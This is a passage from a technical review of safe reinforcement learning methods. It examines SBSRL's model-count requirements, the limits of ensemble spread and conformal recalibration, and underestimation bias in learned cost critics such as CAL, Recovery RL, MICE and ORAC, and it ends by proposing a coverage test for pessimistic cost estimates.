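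When no policy meets both conditions, every policy that passes the cost test visits only regions that are already well known. Exploration then ends, and SBSRL returns the best of these policies. Unlike SOOPER, it doesn't need an exploration bonus. If the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, the second condition has no effect.

The safety proof requires just one of the M models to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics at every state and action. Nobody has to know which one it is. A policy that costs at most d − Δ in that model costs at most d in reality if

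Δ = ζ·√n·H²·C/σ_w,

where C is the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs therefore keeps its expected cost within the budget. Tokmak and colleagues have to assume that the true function resembles their random ones, whereas here it can be any fixed function that satisfies the norm bound. The price is that the user must know B again.

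A random model comes within ζ of the truth with a probability of at least exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ)). The small-ball exponent φ describes how rarely a random function stays within ζ of its mean everywhere, and B²/2 allows for the distance between the prior mean and the truth. All n state variables must be close at once, so their probabilities multiply. To make the chance that all M models miss no larger than δ, SBSRL needs

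M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ))).

With B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is 35 models for one state variable, 444 for two, about 66,000 for four and about 2 × 10¹¹ for ten. Each further variable multiplies the number by 12. Making δ a hundred times smaller multiplies it by only about 2.5.

The exponent can also be much larger than 2. Suppose H = 100, C = 1, σ_w = 0.1, the prior standard deviation is 1, and the known safe policies leave a margin of 10 in the budget. The allowance Δ has to be smaller than that margin, so for one state variable ζ must be below 0.0001. A normally distributed value has a probability of about 0.00008 of being that close to its mean. The exponent is therefore at least 9.4, even if the function has to be that close at only one input, and M rises from 35 to about 62,000.

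### What the experiments used

Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in all their Gaussian process experiments. Even in the generous case, the formula requires more than that for a single state variable. They chose 30 to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses, and found a workable safety allowance by experiment. In simulation, SBSRL had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over five random seeds, it met the cost constraint in every episode of both tasks and ended with nearly optimal reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average prediction violated it in both tasks.

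Most of these runs also drew each transition separately instead of following one fixed function, a shortcut the theorem doesn't cover. In a direct comparison, the shortcut and the method from the theorem earned similar rewards, and neither violated the constraint. A third variant, which drew new functions after every episode, had small violations in the cart task.

Gaussian processes become too slow for larger systems, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version that uses an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and has its own learned cost estimate, and the policy must satisfy the constraint under all five. They state that none of the theorems apply to this version.

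They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They first trained the networks on recorded data, then ran each task from five such starting points with five seeds each. All 25 runs of every task stayed safe throughout, again meaning that average cost stayed within the limit. A comparable method without pessimism exceeded the limit in some tasks. In the cart task, larger ensembles stayed further below the limit and earned slightly less reward.

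On the remote-controlled race car from the SOOPER experiments, the ensemble worked with 45 numbers because they included past measurements and commands to compensate for delays. It started from 25,000 recorded transitions and then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs with different seeds. SBSRL stayed within its collision budget and improved on the initial policy's reward, while the version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. With seven state variables, B = 1 and φ = 2, the formula would have required about 120 million models. The experiment used five, so its success must be due to something the worst-case theorem doesn't account for, such as dynamics that are easier to learn than the worst case or recorded data that already cover most of the track.

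### What an ensemble's spread measures

The networks in an ensemble usually share a design and train on much the same data, but they differ in their random initial weights and in the order or selection of training examples. The standard deviation of their predictions measures how much these random differences affect the result. Training makes the predictions similar near the data, so the spread there is small. Far from the data, training constrains the predictions less and they often differ, so a large spread is a useful warning sign.

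A Gaussian process with a commonly used kernel returns to its full prior variance far from all measurements, but networks with the same design may all extend the same pattern in the same way. Suppose five networks have learned from a car driving slowly, when its tyres always grip. They predict that the car needs 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 metres to get through a fast corner. The tyres slip, and the car actually needs 5 metres. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.07, so their mean is wrong by 14 standard deviations. The spread measures only the part of the error that differs between networks, so a constraint that has to hold under all five gives no protection here, and neither would a hundred more networks trained on the same slow laps.

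Five models would be few even if they shared no errors. If the true system were a sixth draw from the same distribution, a policy chosen beforehand would have a 17% chance of a higher cost in the true system than in any of the five models. Reducing this to 5% would take 19 models. The real risk may be higher, because the learner uses the models to choose its policy. It searches for one with a high reward and a low predicted cost in all five, which favours policies whose cost the models underestimate.

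### Recalibration on held-out data

If the spread is too small, the learner can try to correct it with data that the networks haven't seen. It divides the prediction error on each held-out transition by the spread, then multiplies all future spreads by a number at least as large as most of these ratios. Conformal prediction gives the exact number, which for 999 held-out ratios and a target of 95% is the 950th smallest ratio. If the next transition comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error lies within the widened interval with probability at least 95%. The rule needs no norm bound, Lipschitz constant or assumption about the networks, and it works in any number of dimensions. However, successive transitions in one episode resemble each other, so a careful test would hold out whole episodes.

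This 95% is an average over the states in the held-out data, whereas SafeOpt counts a model as calibrated only if its intervals are right for all inputs at all times. Suppose 1% of the held-out transitions come from fast corners, and the intervals there are always wrong. The intervals can still be right 99% of the time overall. But if a new policy spends 30% of its time in fast corners, the intervals will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

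The more a new policy changes how often each state and action is visited, the more often the confidence intervals can be wrong. If the new policy visits no state and action more than w times as often as the old one did, its rate of wrong intervals is at most w times the old rate. With an old rate of 5%, the limit is 10% when w is 2 and 100% when w is 20, which guarantees nothing. No finite w exists when the new policy visits states that the old one never did. Even small changes compound within an episode. If the new policy is up to 1.1 times as likely to choose each action, a sequence of 50 actions can become up to 117 times as likely.

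Recalibrating the confidence intervals after each episode helps with the policy that has just run. If the intervals were too narrow, the learner will find out from the new data, but only after the agent has visited the affected states. The learner then updates its policy, and the data shift again. An assumed norm bound or Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because it limits the function at untried inputs, however the learner chose its data. Held-out data can't replace such an assumption, although they can show that it is false.

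The 25,000 transitions recorded on the race car came from a safe but slow policy. The team could use held-out laps from that recording to measure how well the networks predict that policy's driving, but it learned whether the faster policies were safe only by running them.

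## Learned cost estimates in deep reinforcement learning

The networks trained on those 25,000 transitions predict the car's next state. Much of deep reinforcement learning skips this step and trains a cost critic, a network that takes a state and an action and directly predicts the total cost that will follow under the current policy. The critic serves the same purpose as OptPess-LP's pessimistic cost or SOOPER's Q, but ordinary training does nothing to make it pessimistic.

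After a transition from s to s′ with cost c, training moves the critic's prediction Q(s, a) towards the target

c + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would take next. This step, called a backup, uses the critic's own prediction at s′ in place of the costs still to come, so learning doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode. If hitting a post costs 10 and γ is 0.9, the critic learns a cost of 10 for the action that hits the post, 9 for the action before it and 8.1 for the one before that. Errors travel backwards in the same way.

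### Why the predictions are too low

A policy that tries to avoid cost picks actions with low predicted costs, which can be low because the action is harmless or because the critic is wrong. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each prediction is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8.87 on average. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is 6.92 on average.

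Backups widen this gap. If the predictions at s′ are already too low by b on average, picking the lower one adds 1.13, and discounting leaves a gap of 0.9·(b + 1.13) at s. The gap is 1.0 after one backup and 4.2 after five, and it settles at about 10.2. With γ = 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a true discounted cost of 10, so this critic would predict almost no cost for it. Real critics should do better, since their errors are not drawn independently at every backup and the policy doesn't always choose the action with the lowest prediction.

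The same effect makes reward predictions too high, but Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why errors in cost matter more. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas a cost prediction has to be compared with a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 27 and the critic predicts 24. A primal-dual algorithm will then reduce its penalty on cost when it should increase it. The agent may eventually correct the prediction from new data, but only after incurring the cost.

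Wu and colleagues compared the cost predictions of SAC-Lag's critic with average costs over 100 episodes on two simulated tasks. SAC-Lag is a primal-dual algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. The predictions were far too low, and the policy often broke its constraint. Algorithms that learn from fresh data can also underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, a primal-dual method and CPO, which keeps each policy update small and within the predicted budget. Compared with averages over 1,000 episodes, both critics' predictions were consistently too low during training in several environments.

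### Adding a margin from an ensemble

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to train E critics on the same data from different initial weights and use

Q̄(s, a) + k·σ(s, a),

where Q̄ is the mean of their predictions and σ the standard deviation. If five critics predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation 1.41, so k = 2 gives 12.8. The formula looks like SafeOpt's confidence bound, and Wu and colleagues call it an upper confidence bound.

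CAL also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget. This steadies the policy near the budget, so the agent collects more data there and the critics' estimates differ less. The paper proves that, with a large enough penalty, learning converges near a locally optimal policy, but it doesn't prove that the cost estimate lies above the true cost.

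Without the margin, at k = 0, CAL violated its constraints much more often. On two tasks in which a simulated robot has to press the right button among obstacles, it never reached a policy that satisfied them. A higher k generally reduced cost, but too high a value also reduced reward. On one of the button tasks, even the estimate with the margin failed to overestimate the cost early in training, when the agent most needs a conservative estimate. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn.

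CAL also set bids on a real advertising platform, where it could update its policy only once a week. In the fourth week, it still missed the advertisers' targets for return on investment 17.3% of the time, a useful improvement on the 19.5% for the best of four other algorithms. It also brought in more than twice as much in payments.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for learning from recorded data alone. It describes k as controlling the confidence level but doesn't say what level a given k provides. On four tasks in which simulated robots have to run without exceeding a speed limit, its method was the only one of seven to stay within the cost limit every time, with costs between 0 and 89% of the limit.

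The theory bounds how much the learned policy's cost can exceed that of the policy that produced the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0001 between the two policies, the bound allows an increase of about 141, which is more than the highest possible total discounted cost of 100. A tighter bound wouldn't help much here either, because a policy trained to imitate the recorded data had costs of 4 to 19 times the cost limit.

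### What k does not tell the user

For a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the true cost would be below the estimate with a probability of 97.7% at k = 2 and 69% at k = 0.5. CAL used k = 0.5 on two of its tasks. But these percentages don't apply because, as with ensembles of dynamics models, σ doesn't include errors that all the critics share. The downward bias is one such error, since every critic learns from targets that favour low predictions. If five critics predict about 8.9 for an action with a true cost of 10, and their standard deviation is 0.1, k would have to be about 11 for the estimate to reach the true cost.

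Researchers therefore choose the multiplier k by trying several values and comparing rewards and violations. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot every value that is too low causes harm. A value that works on one task may also fail on another where costs are rarer. SafeOpt's users can at least go back to the multiplier given by its theorem, but critic ensembles have no such formula.

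Another option is to take the highest prediction in the ensemble. In the example with two actions, suppose each action has two critics with independent errors. Taking the higher prediction for each action and then the lower of the two results gives 10.2 on average instead of 8.87, so the bias almost disappears. If the two critics make identical errors, the average stays at 8.87. The maximum also can't add a large margin, because with five critics it is never more than two standard deviations above the mean. Using k = 2 is therefore always at least as cautious.

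### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build pessimism into the training of a single critic. The cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the critic predicts a probability of failure. Training minimizes

α·( E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q] ) + ½·E_data[(Q − target)²].

Both averages in the first term use recorded states. The first average uses the recorded actions, and the second uses actions the current policy would choose in those states. Training therefore raises predictions for actions the policy favours and lowers them for actions common in the data.

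For a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target + α·( π(a | s)/μ(a | s) − 1 ),

where μ(a | s) is the share of the data from state s in which the agent took action a. Let α be 0.01 and the target 2%. If the policy chooses an action half the time but it makes up only 5% of the data, its prediction rises to 11%. An action that the policy chooses 10% of the time and that makes up half the data falls to 1.2%. The prediction is pessimistic on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action. And if the data come from the current policy, the two shares are equal and the correction vanishes.

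Before acting, the agent samples an action from its policy and accepts it if

Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)·(d − F),

where d is the permitted probability of failure and F the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.10 and F = 0.04, the threshold is 0.0006. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest prediction, whether or not it passes. This brings back the problem that the critic was meant to solve. If all 100 actions have a 10% chance of failure and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the lowest prediction is about 5%.

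Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy fails with a probability of at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2κ)·γ·A/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates, κ limits the divergence between successive policies, and A is how much the new policy's choice of action in any one state can change the later risk. If the critic underestimates, Δ is negative and the bound gets worse. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and A = 0.01, the last term alone is 14, although a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require κ of about 0.00000013, so the policy would hardly change from one update to the next.

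In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent starting without data cannot avoid failure entirely, because it has to fail a few times to learn what failure is. A signal that is 0 until the crash gives no warning, unlike SafeOpt's g. The idea is still in use; Guo and colleagues, for example, pretrain their cost critics with a similar term.

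### Learning how to recover

Some of those first failures can happen under supervision. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collect examples of constraint violations before the task begins and use them to train a risk critic:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, this is the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. A task policy pursues reward and proposes actions. If the risk of an action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead.

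A discount factor below 1 lowers the estimated risk of distant failures. With γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, a crash predicted with certainty six steps ahead has an estimated risk of 0.26, so the task policy stays in control. At five steps the estimate is 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over, which is too late if the robot needs six steps to stop.

The method also has to keep the task policy from learning incorrectly when the recovery policy overrides it. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy brakes, the robot stops safely. Thananjeyan and colleagues record that result under the proposed action instead of the braking action. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive into the wall leads to braking, which earns little reward if the task is to reach a goal.

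The paper claims protection only if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the risk. SOOPER's fallback policy is trusted in advance, but here the recovery policy is trained to minimize the risk estimated by the same critic that triggers it. If the critic rates a dangerous action as safe, it may fail to trigger the recovery policy, or the recovery policy may choose that action itself.

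Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times as good as the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as good on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. These ratios don't show how many violations remained. The need for prior examples also limits the method to dangers that someone can demonstrate without unacceptable harm or expense.

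### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, MICE, collects its examples as it learns. It stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an intrinsic cost, an artificial penalty, near them:

cᴵ(s) = √( Σᵢ ξ/(lᵢ² + ξ) ),

where the sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, lᵢ is the distance to each after compression to fewer dimensions, and ξ is 0.001. If all ten are at a distance of 0.01, the penalty is about 3. At 0.1 it is 0.95 and at 1 it is 0.1, before the algorithm rescales it. The critic then learns from the target c + β·cᴵ + γ·Q(s′, a′).

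The algorithm adjusts β by comparing the critic's predictions with costs along sampled trajectories. β rises when the predictions are too low and falls when they are too high. The update also multiplies β by γⁿ after n updates, so the penalty eventually disappears. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.007 after 500 updates.

This fading is what allows Gao and colleagues to prove that the critic converges to the true optimal cost. Their proof covers a finite MDP in which the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, and the agent has to try each action in each state infinitely often. That includes the unsafe ones, so the theorem describes what happens after unlimited violations. A second theorem limits the cost of each updated policy to

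d − I + √(2κ)·γ·A/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the total intrinsic cost. The last term has the same form as Bharadhwaj and colleagues', and it can be just as large.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost budget of 25 and six random seeds. They counted a violation when the average cost exceeded the budget. MICE had far fewer violations than the other methods on the navigation tasks and none on the running tasks, with similar or higher rewards. The gap between its predicted and measured costs approached zero.

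Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant worked less well. Constants of 3, 5 and 15 all reduced reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. It therefore matters where the critic is pessimistic, as well as how pessimistic it is. But the memory contains only places where the agent has already incurred a cost, so a new kind of danger far from all of them adds almost nothing to the prediction.

### When pessimism stops exploration

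A critic that is too pessimistic causes a different problem, which *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates in a small maze. The short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long path always costs 4, and the budget is 5. If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which satisfies the constraint in an ordinary CMDP. The agent in this test must instead keep the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), within the budget. The short path has a CVaR of 20, so only the long path is acceptable.

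An existing risk-averse algorithm, WCSAC, found the long path in 6 of 10 runs and often took neither path. With a 10% chance of a guard, it succeeded in only 3 runs. McCarthy and colleagues think its critic overestimated the cost of the long path. An agent that avoids a path because its predicted cost is high collects no data that could lower the prediction, so the error can last indefinitely. When the prediction is too low, the agent takes the path and collects data that correct it, though it may crash in doing so.

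Their algorithm, ORAC, explores with an optimistic estimate of the risk. Several critics predict the whole distribution of costs in the form of quantiles. For each quantile, ORAC takes the mean of the predictions minus β standard deviations and averages the results over the worst cases. The exploring policy then shifts its actions towards higher values of

(optimistic reward) − λ·(optimistic CVaR of cost),

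where λ grows as the predicted cost rises relative to the budget. ORAC found the long path in all 10 runs with the more frequent guard and in 8 with the rarer one.

Unlike SafeOpt, ORAC has no certified set to limit where the agent explores optimistically. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a safe final policy. They fixed β beforehand, at 2 in the maze and 1 elsewhere, so, like k, it isn't tied to a stated probability.

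In larger tests, the final policies improved only modestly. On a task with moving obstacles and a budget of 10, the average cost over the worst half of episodes was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC, at similar reward. When the budget applied to the worst quarter, both exceeded it, ORAC at 12.7 and WCSAC at 11.4. In a simulation of a building's energy system, both met their limit. Rewards in that task were penalties, and ORAC's were about 8% smaller.

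### Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply the ensemble maximum to agents that no longer train. Such an agent adapts to a new task by reading the history of its own attempts while its network stays fixed. A shield checks its proposed actions against

b(s, a) = B − maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a),

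where B is the remaining budget and the Qᵢ are the critics' predictions, which also depend on the history. If b is negative, the action's predicted cost exceeds the budget. The shield then multiplies the action's weight by e^b, so overspending by 1 reduces the weight to 37% and overspending by 5 to 0.7%.

An action can therefore fail the check and still be the most likely choice. Suppose the agent has two actions and chooses one of them 90% of the time. If that action would exceed the budget by 1 and the other would stay within it, the shield lowers the first action's probability only to 77%. In tasks with continuous actions, the shield chooses among eight samples from the agent's policy. Kwon and colleagues tested a strict version that rejects actions that fail the check, but it reduced cost only slightly and not on every task.

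Their theorem covers one step. After an action with margin b, the best margin available at the next step is at least

b − (Bellman error) − L·ε.

The Bellman error is the amount by which the critic's prediction falls short of the actual cost plus the prediction for the next state. The last term covers errors in the learned dynamics, where ε bounds those errors and L bounds the critic's sensitivity to them. If the two errors add up to 0.1 at each of 100 steps, they can use up a margin of 10. Since the Bellman error depends on the actual cost, the agent can measure it only after the step. Kwon and colleagues state that the result does not certify the safety of the running system.

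They compared the shield with the same kind of agent without it, called SCARED, over a range of budgets:

| Benchmark | Change in return | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| SafetyPoint | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| SafetyCar | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| SafetyAnt | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The shielded agent exceeded its budget mainly when the budget was close to zero. In SafetyPoint and SafetyCar, it also had higher costs than SCARED in the first few episodes, when it had little history to use. The averages don't show this early difference, although the first episodes matter most for safe exploration. In SafetyHalfCheetah, where the learned dynamics were least accurate, the shield was so conservative that return fell sharply.

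### Are fewer violations enough?

Defenders of these methods can reply that reducing violations is useful even without a proven bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that learning complex skills without any failure is probably impossible, so the realistic aim is to fail less often. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to take a milk carton out of a fridge. Each time it tips the carton over, someone has to clean up before learning can continue, so halving the number of spills halves that work.

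This argument is good when failures can be repaired and the task resembles the one the researchers tested. It is weaker when a single failure is unacceptable, because halving a small probability of failure may still leave it too high. It also doesn't help a user with a new robot choose k or predict how often the critic will be wrong. A theorem would provide that information if its assumptions held, and a good measurement could provide some of it.

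### A coverage test for cost critics

The comparisons by Wu, Gao and their colleagues are a starting point, but they report the average gap between predicted and true cost. Suppose a critic's predictions are 1 too high in 90% of states and 9 too low in the other 10%. The average gap is zero, yet the critic may be missing exactly the dangerous states. A coverage test would instead count how often the true cost exceeds the pessimistic estimate:

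1. Choose k and the claimed coverage, for example 95%, before seeing any test results.
2. Run the agent in a simulator with all its safety checks active. From each episode, pick one step at random and record the state, the action and the pessimistic estimate.
3. Put the simulator back into that state, take the same action and follow the policy to the end. Repeat this many times and average the cost.
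4. Count the cases in which this average is higher than the estimate.

If the cost exceeds the critic's estimate in none of 59 independent cases, the estimate is high enough at least 95% of the time, with 95% confidence. If the cost exceeds the estimate three times, the same conclusion requires 153 cases in total. The test has to use actions the agent chooses, because the agent's preference for low predicted costs creates the bias. Testing on random actions could make the critic seem much more accurate than it is for the actions the agent chooses.

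Harmless states can also inflate the score. If 96% of states lead to no cost, a critic that always predicts zero has 96% coverage but never identifies a dangerous state. The test should therefore also include at least 59 states in which the true cost exceeds the remaining budget, and report their results separately. It should cover early training and score each new policy with the critic from before the update, since the agent relies on that critic when it first tries the new policy.

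The averages take a lot of simulation. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, an average over 1,000 episodes still has a standard error of 0.63. Running 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps for each of 59 cases could take 59 million steps, about six times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train each agent. Critics that predict quantiles, such as ORAC's, need less simulation to check, because each episode tests the prediction. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the cost should exceed the predicted 95th percentile about 50 times. If it does so 80 times, the prediction is almost certainly too low.

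A good result would apply to the policies and tasks in the test, and k would need a new test on any task that differs much from those. On a physical robot, the third step would mean repeatedly returning to dangerous states, so the test has to stay in simulation, and its result is only as reliable for the real robot as the simulator is.
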